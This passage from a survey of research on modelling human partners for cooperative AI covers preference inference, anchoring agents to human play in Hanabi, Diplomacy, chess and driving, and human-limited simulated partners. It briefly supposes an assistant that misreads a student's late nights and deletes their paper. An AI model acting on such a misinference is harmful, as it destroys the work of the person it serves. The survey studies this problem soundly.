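Σ *p*(θ | *h*) *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ)

This is the average reward over all possible houses θ, weighted by how likely each one is. Digging a foundation scores well early because most houses need one, while decorations have to wait until the person has revealed more of the plan.

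In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or remove from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with the standard algorithm built only 7%.

Training also required a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two of them planned to maximise reward, one of them in a roughly noisily rational way. Both predicted real players badly, with cross-entropy losses of 12.2 and 6.9, compared with 1.9 for the best clone. They also built too fast, completing at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, while people completed 80%. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst when paired with the other simulated builders. The best assistants were trained with models that combined a clone with planning, although the clones learned from only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

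In a later study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

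People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (*p* < .05). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

The comparison with imitation is less convincing, because the imitating assistant learned from simulated building data and only about nine sessions with a human expert. The task also suits the method, since people had a blueprint of exactly what to build and the assistant had trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses. The study is therefore good evidence that an assistant can infer a definite goal from someone's actions, but it provides little evidence about people whose wishes are vague or change as they work.

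### Separating wants from mistakes

A more basic objection is that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy. A combination fits the person's observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Many combinations do. Suppose a cook always makes tomato soup:

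| What the cook wants | How the cook chooses |
|---|---|
| Tomato soup | Picks the best option |
| Onion soup | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Makes tomato soup out of habit |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so further observation cannot tell them apart. The explanation in the last row uses the same trick as the zero utility that makes Yu and colleagues' lemma nearly trivial. An agent that acts on the wrong explanation can incur a large loss. For any policy it adopts, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

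Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program in which the person wants whatever they do, and does it, needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to add details, such as how strong each bias is and when it applies. Simplicity also cannot rule out the onion-lover who always picks the worst option, since reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

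They proved the results about the odd explanations for any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs some assumptions, not drawn from observation, about what people want or how they fall short of it. They call these "normative assumptions". They do not think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about when someone has made a mistake and so must share some of these assumptions. But people's judgments vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked, so designers will have to choose which judgments to build in.

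The noisily rational model is an assumption of this kind. Because β is positive, the model excludes a cook who always picks the worst option. But in the model, mistakes are random, so a consistent mistake counts as evidence of what the person wants.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an agent with the wrong model of the student might conclude that they enjoy writing at night. It might then delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

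Wrong assumptions about how a person errs can harm inference more than the errors themselves. Chan, Critch and Dragan compared the two effects in simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021). In one case, a person in a grid maze looks only a few steps ahead, so they go to a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further away. An agent that assumes noisy rationality with β = 10 concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. An agent given the correct model of the person's irrationality inferred the rewards far more accurately.

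### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of recordings, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but the agent still gets that person's reward function badly wrong. The squared error in θ can exceed half its maximum possible value.

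The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of only the actions that appear in the recordings. For example, someone with a very unusual preference might be extremely likely to turn the wheel by exactly 12.3 degrees, but no more likely than anyone else to turn it by 12.2 or 12.4. If the recordings contain a 12.3-degree turn, the agent misses the best evidence about what this person wants. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

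The encouraging result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount *c*. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as θ increases, it does not become attractive again as θ increases further. The average error then satisfies

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) · *D*

Here θ̂ is the inferred value, θ* is the true one, and *D* measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour in the situations the person encounters. Halving *D* halves the limit on the error. The guarantee is weak when *c* is small, and Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems in which the condition fails.

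The researchers tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The agent had to infer the location of the pad from a clone of their play. The agent's estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the player from near-perfect play towards the clone.

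The experiment supports the optimistic view, but the agent had to infer only one number and the models improved in a very orderly way. The proofs also assume that enough data would identify the true reward function if the model of the person were correct, so they do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. A small error in θ can still lead to harmful behaviour in a new environment that magnifies the error.

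### Learning a person's biases

An agent might learn people's biases from data instead of assuming particular ones. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people in grid mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and some misjudged risks, and each kind was simulated both with and without random noise. A neural network learned how these simulated people turned their wants into actions.

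Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. In one version, the agent was also told what the person wanted in some of the mazes. In another, the network started as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted to the person's behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent could earn by acting on what it inferred the person wanted, averaged over all the simulated people.

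| Assumption about the person | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learned, with some wants known in advance | 89.5% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with the extra help. The version without help is a clear example of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning, but its estimate of what the person wanted was almost useless.

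The neural network also planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning method earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the learned versions earned less than 90%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for people who choose without random noise, but when an otherwise optimal person chose noisily, the exact method earned only 8.7%, while the learned versions earned more than 90%. The approach has not yet been shown to work with real people, whose biases may differ from one task to the next.

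### Consistent habits

The noisily rational model also fails to learn from repetition. Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* with a person who can take several routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the model is already given the goal of reaching the office quickly, it still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as a separate random event.

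Their alternative assumes that people choose a whole policy noisily and then stick to it:

*P*(π) ∝ exp(β*J*(π))

Here *J*(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Better policies are more likely, but the person may have settled on a worse one, and each action is evidence about which policy they are following.

Suppose 20% of people usually take route A and 80% usually take route B, and everyone follows their habit nine days out of ten. Before seeing a person's choices, the agent gives route A a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. After four days of route A, this person almost certainly has the route A habit, so the prediction for the fifth day rises to 90%.

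Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate possible policies because there are far too many to list. The training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another, and it needs no human data if the goal is known. In three kitchen layouts from the game Overcooked, the noisily rational model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing, while the new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate human play.

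Agents that trained with the new model also cooperated better, scoring higher with a human proxy than agents that trained with the noisily rational model. Giving these agents a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising, since the new model's main purpose was to adapt to a partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test the agents with real people.

They expect the model to also improve estimates of what people want, but left this for future work. The model could also introduce errors. Someone may take route A every day out of habit or because they enjoy the view, and a model that readily explains repetition as habit may miss that they enjoy the view.

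### Better evidence about wants

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is one of several studies that year that add information or assumptions to the basic model. Its robot starts from noisily rational demonstrations and asks the person to explain specific points. This helps when a demonstration gives a lot of information about some of the person's preferences and little about others. A person who carries a cup along the edge of a table may like that route or may not have thought about the risk, and an explanation can show which is true. The robot still has to assume that the explanation is honest and that the person understands their own reasons.

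*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare two answers, and the system usually infers how good the answers are by assuming the same β for every comparison. The paper proposes giving less weight to comparisons that are likely to reflect a bias. For example, if people tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, choosing the longer one should count for less. The method requires knowing which biases to look for.

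People may also still be learning the task or what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that assuming such a person's choices improve over time is not enough to infer their preferences, because the choices may reveal too little about the options the person rejects. The study obtains guarantees by assuming noisy rationality, but notes that this model is unrealistic for people with limited abilities. To choose with exactly the probabilities the model specifies, a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly.

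### Whether people have a utility function

All these methods assume that there is a utility function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) challenges this assumption. It argues that people are not noisily rational and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. It also argues that preferences change over time and depend on context, so satisfying them cannot be the goal of an AI system that helps with many different things.

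One difficulty is that a person may be unable to rank two options. Suppose someone cannot decide between a career in music and one in medicine. If the two were equally good to them, a small pay rise in medicine should lead them to choose it, but often it does not. A utility function assigns each career a number, so it can represent a preference or a tie but not this kind of indecision. An agent that mistakes the indecision for a tie may treat choosing for the person as harmless.

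*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) aims to extend assistance games, starting from one in which the person has a single utility function and chooses imperfectly. It argues for allowing preferences that leave some options unranked, and utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. For example, someone might not accept a serious burn in return for any number of extra soups.

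The criticism matters less in Overcooked or in the Minecraft study, where the players share a clear goal and the agent needs to know only a few things about them. There, a utility function can be a useful approximation even if people do not have one. That approximation is harder to defend for a general assistant that advises on careers, friendships and health, where people often form their preferences while deciding.

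## Keeping the agent's own play close to human play

An AI system can correctly infer its partner's goal and still confuse them. In Hanabi, both players want points, but a hint helps only if the partner reads it as intended. Some researchers therefore use a model of human play to keep the agent's own moves close to human ones, as well as to predict its partner's moves.

### How a best response drifts

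An agent that practises with a clone of human players may find an odd hint that happens to make the clone play slightly better, since the clone reacts more or less arbitrarily to unfamiliar moves. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the habit, because the reward is the same whether a hint makes sense to people or exploits a quirk of the clone. Hu, Wu and colleagues warn that real players who receive such hints may abandon their usual play, or even quit because their partner seems to make no sense.

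The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* shows that an agent can drift far from human play and still score well in simulation. The agent trained with a clone built from the full collection of human games scored almost as much with the human proxies as the proxies did with copies of themselves, but its cross-entropy loss on human moves was 5.00, compared with 0.54 for the proxies. This drift is harmless only as long as the partner reacts the way the clone does.

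An anchor policy is meant to limit the agent's drift from human play. It is learned from human data, usually by behaviour cloning, and the agent is penalised for departing from it. The agent can still make a better move than a person would, but the more unusual the move, the larger the gain needed to outweigh the penalty.

### The anchoring rule

Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the anchor policy gives action *a*, and let *Q*(*a*) be the total reward the agent expects after taking it. The agent then chooses actions with probability

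*P*(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the moves are worth 0, 1 and 2 points.

| | First move | Second move | Third move | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| λ = 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
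| λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| λ = 0.2 | Under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

A strong anchor makes the agent play almost exactly as people do, while a weak one lets it take the best move nearly every time, even though people rarely do. The agent never plays a move that the anchor gives a probability of zero, however valuable that move is.

The rule follows from a trade-off. Of all possible policies, it gives the highest value of

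Σ *P*(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*)/τ(*a*))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the agent plays exactly like the anchor and grows as the two policies differ more. λ converts this divergence into units of reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. A λ of 0.1 holds the agent only weakly to the anchor in Hanabi, where scores run to 25, but strongly in a game where scores run from 0 to 1.

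If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the rule becomes the noisily rational model with β = 1/λ. An anchored policy is therefore like a noisily rational player who starts from human habits instead of random choice. This is why researchers use the same rule to choose an agent's moves and to predict what people will do.

### Better predictions in chess and Go

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, which combines an anchor policy with planning. The work was motivated by a weakness of pure imitation, which can produce a program that plays worse than the people it imitates. Maia, for example, is a family of chess programs that imitate players of a given rating, each trained on about 10 million online games. Maia chooses its moves without looking ahead, whereas good players calculate. The version that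 imitates players rated about 1900 is clearly weaker than those players, except in very fast games.

Jacob and colleagues added a standard tree search to Maia. The search tries out sequences of moves but favours moves to which Maia gives a high probability, which has roughly the same effect as the anchoring rule. They did the same in Go with a model trained to imitate professional players, and measured how often each program's top-ranked move matched the human move.

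| Players | Clone alone | Clone with the best search setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains are small, but the standard errors are only about 0.1 percentage points. The gains are largest for the strongest chess players, as expected if the search supplies planning that the clone lacks. With the weakest anchor, accuracy for the 1900-rated players fell to 52.4%, which is lower than with the clone alone.

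The search also made the programs much stronger. With suitable settings, they won more than 85% of games against the clone and still predicted people's moves better than the clone did. An agent can therefore become stronger and more human-like at the same time, at least when it starts from a clone that plays worse than the people it copies. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs with people, and chess and Go involve no cooperation.

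### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy involves cooperation. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so players who coordinate can take territory that neither could take alone. If nobody wins, a common scoring system gives each player a share of the score equal to the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get 59%, 33% and 8%.

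In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. Jacob and colleagues' agent plans each turn by considering up to 30 likely sets of orders for every player. It repeatedly samples a choice for each player, updates its estimate of how well each set of orders does against the other players, and applies the anchoring rule. In the long run, the KL divergence of a player's average policy from the anchor is at most *D*/λ, where *D* is an upper limit on the reward, so doubling λ halves the maximum divergence.

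With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the clone and scored about 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than it did when planning without an anchor, and it predicted human orders more accurately. A light anchor can therefore improve the agent's results when the other players behave like people.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method throughout training as well as during play. Its agent, Diplodocus, draws λ values for each player from a range, to allow for some people following human habits closely and others looking harder for the best move. It then chooses its own orders with a low λ.

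After the first turn, that λ is 0.0001, which barely constrains the final choice. Diplodocus will prefer an order that people give a thousand times less often than another if its expected score is just 0.07 percentage points higher. The human data influences Diplodocus mainly through its predictions of other players and through its training, which also determines the orders it considers.

Four agents played against 62 people in a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The people knew that one player was an AI agent but not which one. The ranks below cover the 43 people and agents who played at least five games.

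| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, with a wider range of λ in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. Both anchored agents scored well above the self-play agent DORA, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not clearly distinguish the anchored agents from BRBot. The gap was wider in games among AI agents, where the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

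Agents that started self-play from a model trained to imitate human play, but had no penalty for departing from human play, drifted further from it as training went on.

### Cicero and mixed motives

In the full game of Diplomacy, players also talk privately and can break any promise they make. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, an agent built for this version. The team had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages.

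Cicero's anchor policy takes account of what players have said. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that it will, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero expects an attack and keeps its defences in place. The planning also checks whether keeping a promise would benefit the player who made it, so Cicero does not assume that every promise will be kept.

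Once Cicero has a plan, a language model writes messages that fit the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it is trying to get the recipient to give. Filters then remove many of the messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing with an AI agent. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

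These scores measure Cicero's own success, not how much its allies gained. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% leaves an average of 12.4% for each of the other players. A higher score in Overcooked is good for both players, but in Diplomacy it comes at someone else's expense, and that may be a former ally. The result shows that Cicero could get people to help it and make use of that help, since a player without allies rarely does well. But nobody played with a version of Cicero without the anchor, so we can't tell from the league games how much the anchor contributed.

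*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper lists keeping messages consistent with actions among the abilities still needed for mastery. People who cooperate repeatedly have to consider how a message might affect their relationship later, but Cicero's developers note that it planned its conversations only around the current turn, not the rest of the game.

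### A three-step agent for Hanabi

Hanabi is a cleaner test of cooperation because both players receive the same score. Hu, Wu and colleagues used anchoring three times to build an agent for the two-player game.

The researchers first trained a model to imitate human play, using about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. To represent better players too, they let this clone search ahead while anchored to human play with different strengths, and generated 250,000 new games. Generating them took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. A model trained on these games can imitate players of several skill levels. When playing with itself, it averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points, depending on the level, while the original clone averaged 19.7.

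The second step was to train a best response to this improved model. During training, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)

where τ is the original clone and λ is 0.1. This is the anchoring rule without the randomness, and it acts mostly as a tie-breaker. Suppose one hint leads to an expected 20.0 points and people give it half the time, while another leads to 20.1 points but people give it 1% of the time. The agent values them at 19.93 and 19.64, so it gives the ordinary hint. It would choose the unusual hint only if the advantage were more than about 0.4 points.

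In the third step, during the game, the agent simulates what might follow each possible move. It is strongly anchored to the policy from the second step, so it changes its move only if the simulated results differ greatly. This step is meant to prevent disastrous moves in situations that never came up in training.

The researchers compared this agent with a plain best response to the clone. They recruited 56 players of mixed ability. Each played one game with either agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which. Teams that lost all three lives scored zero. The table gives average scores.

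| Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the three-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The human experts' low average is surprising, since they had all played for more than 500 hours. They did very well with other experts, who share a few well-known sets of conventions, but badly with beginners. Being skilled and human is evidently not enough if the two players' conventions differ. The three-step agent averaged 2.64 points more than the human experts, but the standard errors are 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

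These results give no real evidence that the three-step agent is better than the plain best response. The plain version did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players, and most of the overall difference comes from a newcomer's single successful game. Without the two newcomers, the averages would be about 0.1 points apart.

A second experiment focused on experts, who each played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. The three-step agent averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, and the plain best response averaged 21.21 over 111 games (*p* = .097). Teams with the three-step agent had perfect scores in 32% of games, compared with 23% for teams with the plain best response (*p* = .058).

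Neither difference is statistically significant. The *p*-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only the chance of a lead in the expected direction. Two-sided tests on the same averages and standard errors would give about .19 and .11. Each expert played many games, so the results are not fully independent. The advantage over a plain best response is plausible, especially with strong players, but these experiments do not establish it. They also do not show which of the three steps would be responsible, because the researchers lacked the resources to test them separately with people.

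### How much human data the anchor needs

Hu, Wu and colleagues report that methods without human data scored about 16 points with a similar human proxy, while both of their agents scored about 23. The gap is large, but one of their agents had trained with the proxy itself, and the other with a model derived from it. They excluded the methods without human data from their tests with people because they considered it unfair to compare them with agents that use such data.

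The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* gives almost the opposite result when human data is scarce. The researchers trained an anchored agent by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the play of a model trained to imitate humans in 1,858 games. These are its average scores with the human proxies in two-player Hanabi, along with those of other agents.

| Agent | Human games | Average score |
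|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Anchored self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning trains a series of policies, each able to reason further than the last about what a partner's actions mean. It needs no recordings, yet it beat the anchored agent by more than 8 points. In the three-player game, where no off-belief agent was available, the anchored agent averaged 14.03 and the best response to a clone averaged 11.89.

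The problem is probably a poor anchor. The human proxies are also anchored self-play agents, but their anchors came from the full collection of human games. In the two-player game, anchored training cut their share of zero-score games to 0.1% or less, while their accuracy in predicting human moves fell by only 3 to 8 percentage points. So the method works well in Hanabi with a very large dataset, but not with the smaller one available to the challenge's participants.

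The anchored agent in the challenge also lacked two parts of Hu, Wu and colleagues' method: training with a model of people and searching during the game. The result is therefore evidence against anchored self-play with little data, not against every use of an anchor.

### Chess partners for weaker players

Staying close to human play also matters when a person has to continue what the AI started. A chess program may find a brilliant move that only works if the next ten moves are equally precise. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by pairing a strong program with a weak one. The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

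In the "tag team" game, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it. In "hand and brain", a variant that people also play, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one decides how to move it. The opposing team paired the same version of Maia with Leela, a superhuman program trained by self-play.

One of the new agents, Tree, searches ahead using only Maia's judgement of moves and positions, much as Jacob and colleagues' chess program does. Another, Expector, looks two moves ahead, considers who might make them, and picks the move with the best average result. A third, Attuned, is a version of Leela with extra training in the team games.

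All three beat Leela as team partners. Expector did best in tag team, with 66.5% of the points, and Tree did best in hand and brain, with about 60%. In ordinary chess against Leela, however, Tree scored 0.5% and Expector 14%, so a good partner need not be a strong player. Weakness alone does not explain their success as partners, since Maia scored only 40% in hand and brain when it played on its own against Leela's team.

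Expector's own moves in tag team were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. Part of this gap arose because Expector set traps for the weak opponent, which would not help a partner in a purely cooperative task. Expector also left its own partner in positions that were easier to play.

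Expector responds to a prediction of what its partner will do, rather than trying to play like a person. In tag team, this worked better than Tree's human-like search. An agent may therefore fit in with weaker players without an anchor if it predicts them well enough.

Expector kept an advantage even when its predictions were inexact. Hamade and colleagues paired it with models of 23 individual players while it relied on a general model of players with similar ratings. Its median score fell to 53.3%, but it was still significantly ahead in 18 of the 23 cases. The advantage disappeared when they replaced Maia with a weakened conventional chess program that was about as strong but made different kinds of mistakes. They did not test the agents with human partners.

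### Driving with a human anchor

A driving agent has to fit in with strangers who share conventions that no simple reward describes. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) rewarded simulated cars only for reaching their destination, and added a small penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. Habits such as keeping a safe distance therefore had to come from the recordings.

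They tested the agents in 10,000 new traffic scenes. In one test, the same policy controlled every car. In the other, it controlled one car while the rest replayed recorded human driving.

| Policy | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded drivers | Reached the destination among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
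| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

The anchor nearly halved the agent's rate of collisions with recorded drivers. That rate was still no lower than the clone's, but the clone often left the road and reached its destination much less often than the agent did. Cornelisse and Vinitsky observed that the anchored cars kept more distance and drove more like the people around them.

The anchored agent did not copy all of the clone's faults. Recreating the human drivers' recorded actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time because of errors in the data, but the anchored agent left the road in 4% to 6% of cases in its training scenes. A stronger penalty made it leave the road more often, so some of the clone's faults carry over.

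Recorded drivers cannot react to the agent, so they may hit a car that a real driver would brake or swerve to avoid. They also never respond to a polite gesture or take advantage of a cautious driver. The test measures how well an agent anticipates ordinary human driving, which is only part of cooperating with drivers.

Cornelisse, Vinitsky and others returned to the method in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, with a faster simulator and 20 billion steps of practice instead of 140 million. They measured how often the agent caused a collision with a recorded driver. An agent trained by self-play without human data did so in 2.1% of scenes. An anchor from 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%, and three hours reduced it to 0.6%, but 30 hours brought no further improvement (0.8%). An imitation-based system trained on 52 days of driving had a rate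 of 1.6%.

The remaining collisions were also less severe. With the anchor, 2.0% of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without it. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored agents still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

Half an hour of data is enough here, while more than a thousand games of Hanabi are not. One reason may be that the reward and the road layout already rule out most bad driving, so the anchor only has to determine a few broad habits. Hanabi players rely on many detailed conventions, and misreading even one can end the game.

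Much of the improvement may come from not hurrying. The anchored cars took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, while the others took 38. An agent trained by self-play rushes because its training favours early rewards, whereas people usually just want to arrive on time.

Designers can also teach such habits without recordings. GIGAFLOW, a self-play driving system from 2025, learned cautious, natural-looking driving from nine separately tuned reward terms and varied simulations. The anchored method replaces that design work with a short recording, but the researchers did not compare the two systems directly.

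## Giving agents human timing, perception and learning

An anchor policy requires recordings of people. Some researchers hope to get human-like behaviour without recordings by giving simulated players human limits, such as slow reactions, imprecise perception and fading memory.

### Good decisions with limited resources

The approach assumes that people decide well, given how little time, attention and memory they have. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call this resource rationality and trace it to two sources. The first is Herbert Simon's argument in the 1950s that it can be rational to take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The second is the later idea in AI research of a "bounded-optimal" program, which does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run.

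Applied to a person, the idea becomes

π* = the policy in *H* with the highest *J*(π)

Here *J*(π) is again the average total reward, and *H* is the set of policies that a human mind and body can carry out. If *H* contained every possible policy, π* would be perfect play.

The noisily rational model treats departures from perfect play as random. A model that includes human timing, perception and learning gives them causes, so an agent can predict when they will happen. Overcooked players, for example, often stand still because they need time to think. An agent that ignores this might conclude that they like waiting. If it allows for thinking time, it can recognize that they may still want to make as many soups as possible.

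*Computational rationality as a theory of interaction* makes the same assumption about people who use computers. *Towards machines that understand people* (Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta, 2023) proposes computational rationality as a basis for cooperative agents because such a model can be solved again whenever the person's situation changes.

The approach replaces recordings of a particular game with general measurements of human limits, which psychologists have collected for decades. But researchers still must decide which limits matter, and Lieder and Griffiths note that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Human limits also don't determine some conventions, such as whether to swerve left or right.

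### Partners with slow reactions

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) tried this in a two-player version of Lunar Lander. One player fires the main engine to slow the fall, and the other fires the side thrusters to steer. They share a reward for landing gently near the centre of the pad without wasting fuel, and neither can land the craft alone.

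The researchers gave each simulated partner its own set of limits, drawn from these ranges:

| Limit | Range |
|---|---|
| Time to notice and decide | 80–110 ms |
| Time to press a key | 60–80 ms |
| Recovery before the next action | 120–150 ms |
| Smallest noticeable change in speed | 7–11% |

The first two delays total 140 to 190 ms. They vary from one action to the next, with occasional longer lapses. Each key press lasts at least 80 ms.

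The limit on perception follows Weber's law, which states that the smallest change people notice is a fixed proportion of what they are observing. A partner registers a new speed *v* only if

|*v* − *v*₀| ≥ max(0.02, *w*|*v*₀|)

where *v*₀ is the last speed it noticed and *w* is its threshold. With *w* = 0.1 and a last noticed speed of 1.0, the partner notices nothing until the speed has changed by 0.1. Because the comparison is with the last noticed speed, it eventually notices even a slow drift. The minimum of 0.02 prevents superhuman precision at low speeds. A similar rule applies to the craft's tilt.

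Each partner learned to land the craft alone, with the ordinary reward and no bonus for seeming human. The researchers then froze the policies of 45 of these partners and trained a new agent to control the main engine while one partner controlled the side thrusters.

To check whether the limits made play more human-like, they compared the partners with 20 people from their department and its circle of colleagues, all new to the game. Everyone played alone. The researchers described each player with 22 measures and calculated the distance between two groups as

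2 E|*X* − *Y*| − E|*X* − *X*′| − E|*Y* − *Y*′|

*X* and *X*′ are random players from one group, *Y* and *Y*′ are random players from the other, and E is the average. The last two terms correct for variation within each group. The distance from people was 4.12 for partners with limits and 7.41 for agents without them, so the partners with limits were closer to people. They were still distinguishable from people, because two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 3.03.

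| Average | People | Partners with limits | Agents without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
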